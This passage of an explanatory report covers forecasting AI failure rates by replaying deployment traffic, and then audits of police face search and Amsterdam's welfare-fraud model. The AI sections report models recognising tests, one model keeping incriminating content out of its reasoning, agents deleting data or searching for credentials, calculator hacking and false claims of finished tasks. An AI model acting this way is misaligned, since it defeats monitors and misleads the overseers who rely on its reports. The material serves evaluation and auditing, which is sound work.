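| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases, the forecasts were good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. When the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were for extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the prompts predicted no change. Excluding extremism makes the advantage much smaller, at 9 of 10 against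 7 of 10.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with outcomes on a logarithmic scale, but some failures are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, while reusing the GPT-5.2 rates gives about 0.87.

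The team had preregistered a test comparing deployment simulation with that assumption of no change. The score measured how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures, averaged over the 20 kinds of failure. Deployment simulation did better on 11 of them but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). The result depended on a few common failures. Deployment simulation did very well at forecasting lying about tools, but its forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that leaving it out would have given deployment simulation the better average.

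Deployment simulation predicted the rate more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that it is most useful when a model behaves very differently from the last one. However, a developer doesn't know before release which failure rates will change that much.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or estimates from difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The published forecasts come from an improved version of the method, which the team registered in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They beat the estimates from difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake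 in those estimates. Correcting it made the estimates more accurate and raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore say that this result should not count as confirmation.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. The model was forecast to do this less often than its predecessor but did it three times as often. Anyone using such a forecast to approve a release should therefore ask what would happen if the true rate were several times higher.

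### Separating changed conversations from an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A: its failure rate when replaying conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast
- B: its failure rate when replaying conversations that users had with GPT-5.4
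- C: its failure rate in real use

A and B use the same model and test environment, so the difference between them comes from the conversations. B and C use the same kind of conversations, so the difference between them comes from the environment. The two errors multiply:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

The errors can also cancel. If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 10, the forecast is exactly right even though each part is wrong by a factor of two. A developer who checked only the final forecast would not know that it was right by chance.

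Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from that used for ChatGPT, a problem it has since fixed.

This is encouraging because a developer can measure the environment error before releasing a new model, by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and comparing the result with its known live rates. The developer can measure the effect of changed conversations only after users have the new model. That effect was small here, but the releases were only months apart and the product changed little. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

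Failure rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than they changed between models. Changes to the product's hidden instructions may explain some of this variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has the private conversations that this method needs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts.

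The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat can therefore help an outside auditor tell common failures from rare ones, but a 50% difference between two models is well within the forecasts' usual error.

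In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined where forecasts based on WildChat fail. Their analysis included more models, and 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the dataset contains few of the long tasks in which agents fail.

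Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. For failures such as dishonesty, Williams and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error. This makes sense because a confident-sounding answer reveals little about whether the model was uncertain.

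Researchers can also use WildChat to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures.

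They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Another OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it might share the bias. Given the reversals in the ASSERT audit, an outside auditor should repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

OpenAI could measure the error of its WildChat forecasts because it had the live rates. An auditor without those rates for another company's model can't tell whether the error is also about 2.4 times or much larger. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so their conversations may resemble OpenAI's traffic more closely than any other company's. Developers could help by running the public conversations through their own models and publishing how much the results differ from those from their private traffic.

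### Rare failures

In OpenAI's experiments, deployment simulation could not measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

If a model fails in 1 in 10 million conversations, an auditor would have to sample about 30 million at random for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The auditor can reduce that number by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose all the failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations that mention a particular medicine. The failure rate among those is 1 in 10,000, so replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the rate found there by 0.1% gives the rate for all conversations.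 But the auditor has to know which conversations are risky, and will miss any failures outside the chosen ones.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding rare failures automatically. These methods aim to sample transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or an unexpected change of language, while favouring transcripts that the model is likely to produce. The examples can show auditors what a rare failure looks like and when it happens. The number of examples found does not measure the failure rate, because the methods search for failures on purpose.

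Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4. They concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, assuming their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure that the audit can't detect could be much more common.

### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent can edit files, send messages or run programs, and its next action depends on the results. A replay of an earlier conversation therefore has to supply those results. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, and the files and websites may have changed since the conversation took place.

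OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools. OpenAI tested this simulator on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge saw the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

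Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the original tasks. This result is more important than how convincing the simulation is, because a judge could overlook a small difference that changes what the agent does and makes the failure rate inaccurate.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 employee tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra (0.063%) and 73 by the older GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Serious actions were those a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Although the total fell, searches for passwords and other credentials became more common.

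With only 34 flags, Astra's rate on tasks like these could range from roughly 0.04% to 0.09% through chance alone. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety for outside customers, because its employees use Codex differently. The sample included only tasks whose files and conversation the team could reconstruct, so the forecast will be too low if agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to reconstruct.

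### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues compared how test-like GPT-5.2's conversations were in real use, in a replay and in ordinary evaluations. They checked whether a separate copy of the model judged the transcript to be a test, whether the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and whether the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it.

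| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

When asked, the judge recognised nearly every ordinary evaluation, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but it could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones. This doesn't show that the model noticed it was being tested while answering. On the mathematics test, for instance, the model rarely reasoned about grading. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because the model often mentioned being tested and this appeared to affect its behaviour.

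These replays ran GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, which should be the easiest case to make realistic. Replaying agent tasks through newer models gave less reassuring results. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic from several models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

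This check covers only what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If Astra's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model was unaware of it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

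### People missing from the replay

The ChatGPT study replayed conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and anyone using the models through another company's product. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

Users who choose a Temporary Chat or refuse to share their data may have different problems from everyone else, because people with sensitive questions are probably more likely to make those choices. Someone who uploads a medical letter or a tenancy agreement depends on the model reading it correctly, but the study can't show how often it does. The forecasts also don't measure harm to people who never use the chatbot, such as someone who receives a harassing message that it wrote.

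The check after release used the same kind of filtered conversations as the forecast. A close match therefore shows that the method works for the people in the sample, but is not evidence that it works for the people left out.

Williams and colleagues give no failure rates by language, country or age, even for the people included. They removed account identifiers and personal information before the analysis, which protects users but makes some of these comparisons harder. Failure rates by language would be the easiest to add, because a program can usually identify the language from the text.

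OpenAI reports separate tests for users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested, including self-harm and eating disorders. But the prompts are difficult, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates for typical use. The tests also ran with the protections for under-18s switched on, so they don't cover teenagers whom the system misclassifies as adults.

Leaving out a small group may barely change the overall forecast, even if the model fails that group far more often. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000 replies to most users, but in 200 of every 100,000 replies to the 2% who write in a particular language. The overall rate is:

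0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 23.6 per 100,000

If the replay leaves out that 2% of users, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies, which is off by a factor of only 1.18, better than OpenAI's median error of 1.5. Yet if the chatbot writes 100 million replies a month, the group receives 2 million of them, and 4,000 of those contain dangerous advice. The group therefore receives 17% of all the dangerous replies, though it makes up only 2% of users. If the replay does include the group, the forecast could be exactly right, but auditors would still miss the problem unless they calculated the group's rate separately.

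In a random replay of 200,000 conversations, 4,000 would come from this group. The auditor would expect about 8 failures among them, compared with 0.8 if the group had the same rate as everyone else, so the problem would be easy to see. If both rates were ten times lower, the auditor would expect only 0.8 failures in the group and would have a 45% chance of finding none. To expect 8 again, the auditor would need 40,000 conversations from the group. Sampling them directly would take far fewer replays than random sampling, which would need 2 million.

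The auditor also needs to check the grader separately on this group. If the grader catches every dangerous reply in English but only half of those in the other language, the group's measured rate would be 100 per 100,000 instead of 200. Comparing the forecast with live results would not expose the mistake, because the same grader would miss half of the live failures too.

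## From error rates to consequences, and the decision to release

Whoever approves a release needs to know how much harm to expect, and the error rate is only one part of that. For each group, the auditor can estimate:

expected harm = live cases × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × harm when the error stands

Suppose a welfare office uses a system that flags suspicious claims, and staff stop payments on flagged claims unless they notice a mistake. Groups A and B have 10,000 people each. The system checks group A's claims every month, because people in that group have irregular earnings, and group B's once a year. All the figures are invented, with plausible ranges in brackets.

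| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a year | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of checks that wrongly flag a claim | 1% (0.8–1.2%) | 5% (3–7%) |
| Chance that nobody catches the error | 30% (20–40%) | 30% (20–40%) |
| Weeks without payment when the error stands | 4 (2–6) | 4 (2–6) |
| Expected weeks without payment | 1,440 (384–3,456) | 600 (120–1,680) |

Group A's error rate is a fifth of group B's, but group A loses more than twice as many weeks of payments because the system checks group A's claims twelve times as often.

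Although the two ranges overlap, group A is worse off if the chance of catching an error and the harm per error are the same for both groups. Those factors then cancel out, whatever their true values, leaving 960 to 1,440 errors in group A and 300 to 700 in group B. But if people in group B find it harder to appeal and 75% of the errors against them go uncorrected, their total rises to 1,500 weeks, slightly more than group A's.

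The harm figure has to be an average over uncorrected errors, because the errors that staff miss may be the worst ones. Suppose half the errors each cause one week of harm and staff miss 10% of them, while the other half each cause seven weeks and staff miss 50%. Across all errors, the average harm is 4 weeks and staff miss 30%. Multiplying these averages gives 1.2 weeks per error, but the true figure is 0.5 × 10% × 1 + 0.5 × 50% × 7 = 1.8 weeks.

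The office would also want the same calculation for fraud the system misses and for mistakes its staff would make without it. A system that causes 2,000 weeks of wrongly stopped payments may still be an improvement if caseworkers used to cause 5,000.

### What happens between an output and the harm

Human reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Some accept whatever the computer suggests, including its errors, which is called automation bias. Others see so many false alarms that they start to ignore the system. The sepsis model at Tufts raised about six false alerts for every true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually be right but would miss every patient the system had correctly flagged. An auditor therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject and the share of correct outputs that they accept.

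A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong face matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the wrong matches get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, 20% still get through. For face search, the figure is probably closer to 20%, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture.

Police operators reject most of the candidates the software returns. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's count, only about 2% of searches led to a match. If 56% of those searches returned a candidate, as they did nationally before police briefly raised the threshold, operators accepted a match in fewer than 4% of the searches that returned candidates. These figures don't measure how many of those matches were the wrong person, or how often operators rejected the right one.

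The inspectors who reviewed police face search in 2026 found that some investigators acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. At the Scottish rate, those searches would produce about 5,900 matches for investigators.

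Suppose 5% to 30% of these matches identify the wrong person, and officers act on 1% to 10% of the wrong ones without discovering the mistake. Between about 3 and 180 people a year would face police action because of a false match. The percentages are guesses, and the range is wide because so little is known about the reviewers. A more exact test of the algorithm would hardly narrow it. When an MP asked whether anyone had estimated the number of misidentifications, the minister gave no figure and said that the inspectors would look at whether the bias had affected people (Jones, 2026, in *Police*).

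Errors also go uncorrected because the people they affect can't contest them. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, who learned only after filing a complaint that face recognition had flagged him as a possible suspect. The force acknowledged that his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but concluded that it was not racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. Their assessment had not prevented the arrest. Someone who never complains may never learn that there was a match to challenge, and CaraComp reports that police don't always log their searches.

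The risk to each person also depends on how often the system checks them. In the welfare example, someone in group A has a 1% chance of a wrong flag each month, so their chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, if the errors are independent. But something permanent in a person's record may trigger the error, in which case the same 100 people could receive all 1,200 wrong flags, twelve each. The total number of errors is the same, but a person who loses a payment every month may lose their home.

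### The same chatbot alone and with users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this step directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

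When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

Some users left out symptoms that the model needed. Others received a mixture of good and bad suggestions and didn't pick the right one. The calculation above leaves out these failures because it assumes that wrong conclusions come only from wrong outputs that nobody catches. The models alone failed to identify a condition in about 5% of cases, so the calculation would predict at most about 5% wrong conclusions, but users failed in at least 65%. For a system that advises people, the auditor should measure how often their final decisions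 are wrong, and compare that with how often they are wrong without the system.

Replacing the users with another language model would not have revealed the problem. Simulated patients did better than real ones, and their results poorly predicted where real people went wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the audits described earlier, in which one model plays the user and another judges the replies.

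The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so nobody should use these percentages to forecast a current system's performance. A newer model may ask about the missing symptom or state its advice more clearly, but medical exam scores won't show whether it does. A developer can find out by repeating the experiment with the model it plans to release.

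### Who bears a false match in police face search

A false match harms someone in the custody database and may benefit the person in the CCTV picture if police follow the wrong lead. Each search compares one face with about 19 million stored images, so many more people are at risk than police are looking for.

The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches in two ways, once to match the census and once to match arrest records. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 15% of the top-ranked false candidates with the census mix and 9% with the arrest mix. The two mixes differ most in their share of women, who are about half the population but 15% of the arrests. The arrest mix is probably closer to the mix of people police search for, though the two may still differ.

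The laboratory reweighted only the searches. Its test database still had about 30,000 images from each of six groups, and the real database is surely not balanced this way. The results are therefore a poor guide to the total number of false candidates in each group, but a reasonable guide to the risk for any one person, because with equal numbers of images, a group's share of the false candidates is proportional to its risk per image. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of images, adding more white men to the database produces more false matches with white men, but the risk to each of them stays about the same.

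At a threshold of 0.7 and with the arrest mix, white men made up 29% of the false candidates, so a white man's image was about three times as likely to come up as a Black woman's. Yet a search for a Black woman was more than eight times as likely to return a false candidate as a search for a white man (71.6% compared with 8.4%). This is because the arrest records contain 68 white men for every Black woman, so many more searches are for people who look like any given white man.

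At a threshold of 0.8, the order may reverse. The laboratory found no false candidates in about 840 searches for white men, while the rate for Black women was 9.9%. If 1% of the year's 291,341 searches were for Black women, about 290 would return a false candidate. Spread over 30,000 images, that is roughly a 1% chance a year for each image, or nearly 10% over ten years. But the true rate for white men could be as high as 0.4% without showing up in 840 searches, and with 68 times as many searches, that rate would put them at greater risk again. The test clearly shows that searches for Black women return false candidates more often at this threshold, but it isn't enough to determine which group bears more risk per person.

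*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls on police forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on a watchlist. The same applies to a database of custody photographs. The inspectors found that police had kept images they should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because their pictures were still in the database.

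### How police chose the threshold

According to *Police*, a written answer from March (Jones, 2026), one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold the council ordered in 2024 would have cut the number that returned a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500.

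Forces complained about the 10,500 searches that no longer produced a lead. If the rest of the UK resembles Scotland, though, operators confirm a match in only about 500 of the 25,000 searches, so at least 10,000 of the lost leads would not have produced a confirmed match. The higher threshold may still have been wrong, because it also removes true matches. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 lost 8% of them, which would be about 40 a month. With blurred street pictures, the loss could be most of the 500, which would make the tool nearly useless.

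Police could have measured this before deciding by running pictures from past cases at both thresholds, using cases in which other evidence, such as fingerprints, had identified the suspect. Cases solved through face search would be less suitable, because they include only matches found at the old threshold.

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but forces said that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said that the decision to return to the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias.

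Ministers' written answers, including Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, and the documents from the police chiefs' council give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory starts sharing initial findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | Police chiefs restore the old threshold; Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
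| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the findings |
| November 2026 | Inspectors publish their review of police face search |

Police ran more than 300,000 searches between restoring the old threshold and telling the public. Hanson answered that the Home Office briefed the regulator before publication, but the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the briefing came only the week before. The regulator called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier, despite regular contact.

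Police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee police forces in England and Wales, were harsher. Their association said in a joint statement (APCC, 2025) that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards and had not told the communities affected. The commissioners wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

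The Home Office replies that the rule requiring two people to review every match predates the tests, and that police have reissued their training. It also asked for the inspection and bought a replacement algorithm. These are reasonable steps, but the defence depends on reviewers catching the errors, and the laboratory didn't test reviewers. When the police chiefs restored the old threshold, nobody had measured how often reviewers miss errors.

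### Options after an audit

Each remedy changes a different part of the calculation. Retraining or a new threshold changes the error rate, excluding a group changes the number of cases, and more review changes the chance that an error goes uncorrected. An organisation can also reduce the harm from each error. If the welfare office kept paying people until they had a chance to reply, someone wrongly flagged might get a worrying letter instead of losing four weeks' income.

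Retraining is the only one of these that can make the system better at its task. Liu and colleagues suggest adding examples of the cases it gets wrong, or giving existing ones more weight. This may make the system worse for other groups, so the auditor has to repeat all the group comparisons, including those that were satisfactory before. For a medical device, a large change may also need a regulator's approval.

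A customer can ask for a newer version instead. Police were using version 5.5 of their face search software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The maker said its updates had greatly reduced the bias, but police would have needed to test that claim. They are waiting for a replacement from another company, Idemia. In 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use in 2026, but forces will now get it from 2027.

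Official descriptions of that replacement algorithm have become more generous over time. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Ministers fairly described this as "no statistically significant bias" at some settings. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test can't support that claim, because it used good pictures of 401 people, and the result applies only if the chief constable chooses a threshold in the right range.

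Moving the threshold is quick and cheap, but it exchanges one kind of error for another, and the two may affect different people. In the laboratory's test, the false positive rate for Black women was far lower at a threshold of 0.85 than at 0.8. But at the higher threshold the software also found fewer of the Black men who were in the database (95.3% instead of 98.9%), while it found 99.6% of the Asian men at both settings. Missed matches mainly harm the victims of the crimes, whereas a higher threshold protects people who might be wrongly matched. A separate threshold for each group could even out the error rates, but operators would have to guess a person's ethnicity from a poor picture, and treating people differently by race may be unlawful.

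Extra review works well for errors that a person can easily recognise. It does little against errors that look right, such as a face match with a close lookalike. To catch those, reviewers need other information, such as whether the suspect was in the same town that day. An organisation can limit extra review to the groups for whom the system does worst, which saves staff time but makes those people wait longer.

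If staff can recognise a group's members in advance, a hospital can exclude them from the system, but Liu and colleagues object that this can legitimise a two-tier service. Suppose a fracture detector misses 5% of fractures in most patients and 50% in patients with abnormal bones, while doctors working without it miss 20%. Excluding the patients with abnormal bones lowers their risk of a missed fracture from 50% to 20%, which is still four times the risk for everyone else. Exclusion is therefore right for now, but the objection stands as long as nobody is working on a detector that includes these patients. The hospital could partly answer the objection by setting a date for the developer to fix the problem and by giving the excluded patients some of the specialist time that the system saves.

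The police database is an easier case. Deleting the photographs that police had no right to keep would remove the people in them from every future search, and police would lose nothing they were entitled to.

Withdrawal is the last option, for errors so serious that continued use is unsafe or unethical. Liu and colleagues advise weighing it against the harm of stopping suddenly, because staff may have stopped using the older method or forgotten how to use it well. The decision is easier before release, when nobody depends on the system.

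### Stop thresholds fixed in advance

People who rely on a system see its benefits every day, while the people it harms may be elsewhere and unaware of it. This can make a cautious decision hard to keep, as when the police chiefs reversed theirs after a month. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a hard stop threshold, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. Medical device makers commonly do this. Everyone with a stake in the system can help set the threshold, and nobody has to argue about it during a crisis.

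A usable rule specifies what to measure, in which groups, on how many cases, and who switches the system off. For example, a police force might check 100 confirmed matches a month in each group and stop using the system if 10 or more are wrong. If the true rate of wrong matches is 15%, the rule has about a 94% chance of stopping the system in the first month. If the rate is 5%, the chance is about 3% a month, or 29% over a year. If the rate is 3%, the chance is about 1% over a year. The people who set the rule have to decide how many needless stops they will accept to catch a bad system early.

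A group with only ten confirmed matches a month could trigger that rule only if all ten were wrong. For small groups, the force could count errors over several months, or stop after fewer errors and accept more false alarms. It should also agree in advance what happens after a stop, including who must approve a restart and what evidence they need. Otherwise the force can switch the system back on when complaints arrive.

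The organisation that benefits from the system may still ignore its own rule. Under the government's November 2026 plans, a new independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules on face recognition. The government says this is for extreme cases, so it would not replace the force's own stop threshold.

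## Trying the system on live cases before full use

A forecast made from test data can be wrong in ways that appear only in live cases. An organisation can try a system on live cases in four ways before putting it into full use.

| | How it works | What it can measure | What it can't measure | Risk to the people in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The system scores live cases, but nobody acts on the results | Error rates on real cases, in each group | How staff and users react | Low, mostly to privacy |
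| Pilot | Staff or users act on the results in a limited number of cases | How people use the system, and what its errors do to those affected | Whether the old process would have done better | Real harm, limited by the number of cases |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases the system handles and which stay with the old process | How much difference the system makes | Harms that are too rare or slow to appear in time | As in a pilot |
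| Staged release | More and more people get the system, with a check before each increase | Rare failures and unexpected uses | Any harm the checks don't look for | Grows at each stage |

The test of Epic's sepsis model at Tufts was a silent run, meaning that no nurse received its alerts. It therefore couldn't show whether nurses would follow up each alert or start ignoring them. A silent run also can't show how the people being scored would react. Once welfare applicants learn that an algorithm counts their past addresses, for example, some may leave one out.

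A silent run is still the best way to measure error rates, because alerts that clinicians don't see can't influence their diagnoses. But staff have to check a random sample of the cases the system didn't flag to learn what it misses. A hospital must also decide beforehand what researchers should do if they see a convincing alert about an untreated patient, since telling the ward would end the silent run for that patient.

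Unlike a simple pilot, a randomised trial compares cases handled with the system to cases handled without it. It can still underestimate the difference if the same caseworkers handle both kinds of cases and apply what they learn from the system to cases handled without it. Assigning whole offices to one process or the other avoids this, but requires more cases because those from the same office tend to be similar.

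### Protecting people in a pilot

People in a pilot may be harmed by errors that nobody has measured yet. A patient can usually refuse to take part, but someone who needs welfare payments can hardly refuse the welfare office's procedure. The organisation running the pilot therefore owes them protections that don't depend on consent.

Before the system affects a decision, the organisation should tell people that it is being used, what information it uses and how to object. Someone with the time and authority to reject the system's output should review that output before it does any harm. Redress means reversing the wrong decision, paying any money owed and removing any flag from the person's record. The organisation should also look for other people affected by the same error, since many of them won't complain.

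Amsterdam had staff review applications flagged by Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register. One employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

Public notice of this kind is useful only if it is accurate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists fewer unnecessary investigations as an advantage of the new method, although the pilot produced more investigations. It does list the model as out of use.

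The people affected had objected well before the pilot. A 15-member council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

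### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it. Amsterdam is an exception because it opened Smart Check to outsiders. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran tests written by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

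Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the first reading, so that it would investigate fewer people but find errors more often.

Smart Check scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

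The city compared groups by false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. By contrast, the caseworkers' own errors affected women and Dutch citizens more.

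The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. The standard formula gives each case this weight:

weight = share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label / share of cases with both

Suppose 28% of cases are non-Dutch, 51% are worth investigating, and 17% are both. Each non-Dutch case worth investigating gets a weight of 0.28 × 0.51 / 0.17 = 0.84, and each non-Dutch case not worth investigating gets a weight above 1. Dutch cases get a weight above 1 if they are worth investigating and below 1 if they are not, so the model no longer learns that one group needs more investigation than the other. Amsterdam's changes followed this pattern, except that it divided people into Western and non-Western nationalities.

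After reweighting, the gap in false positive share almost disappeared. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the existing bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

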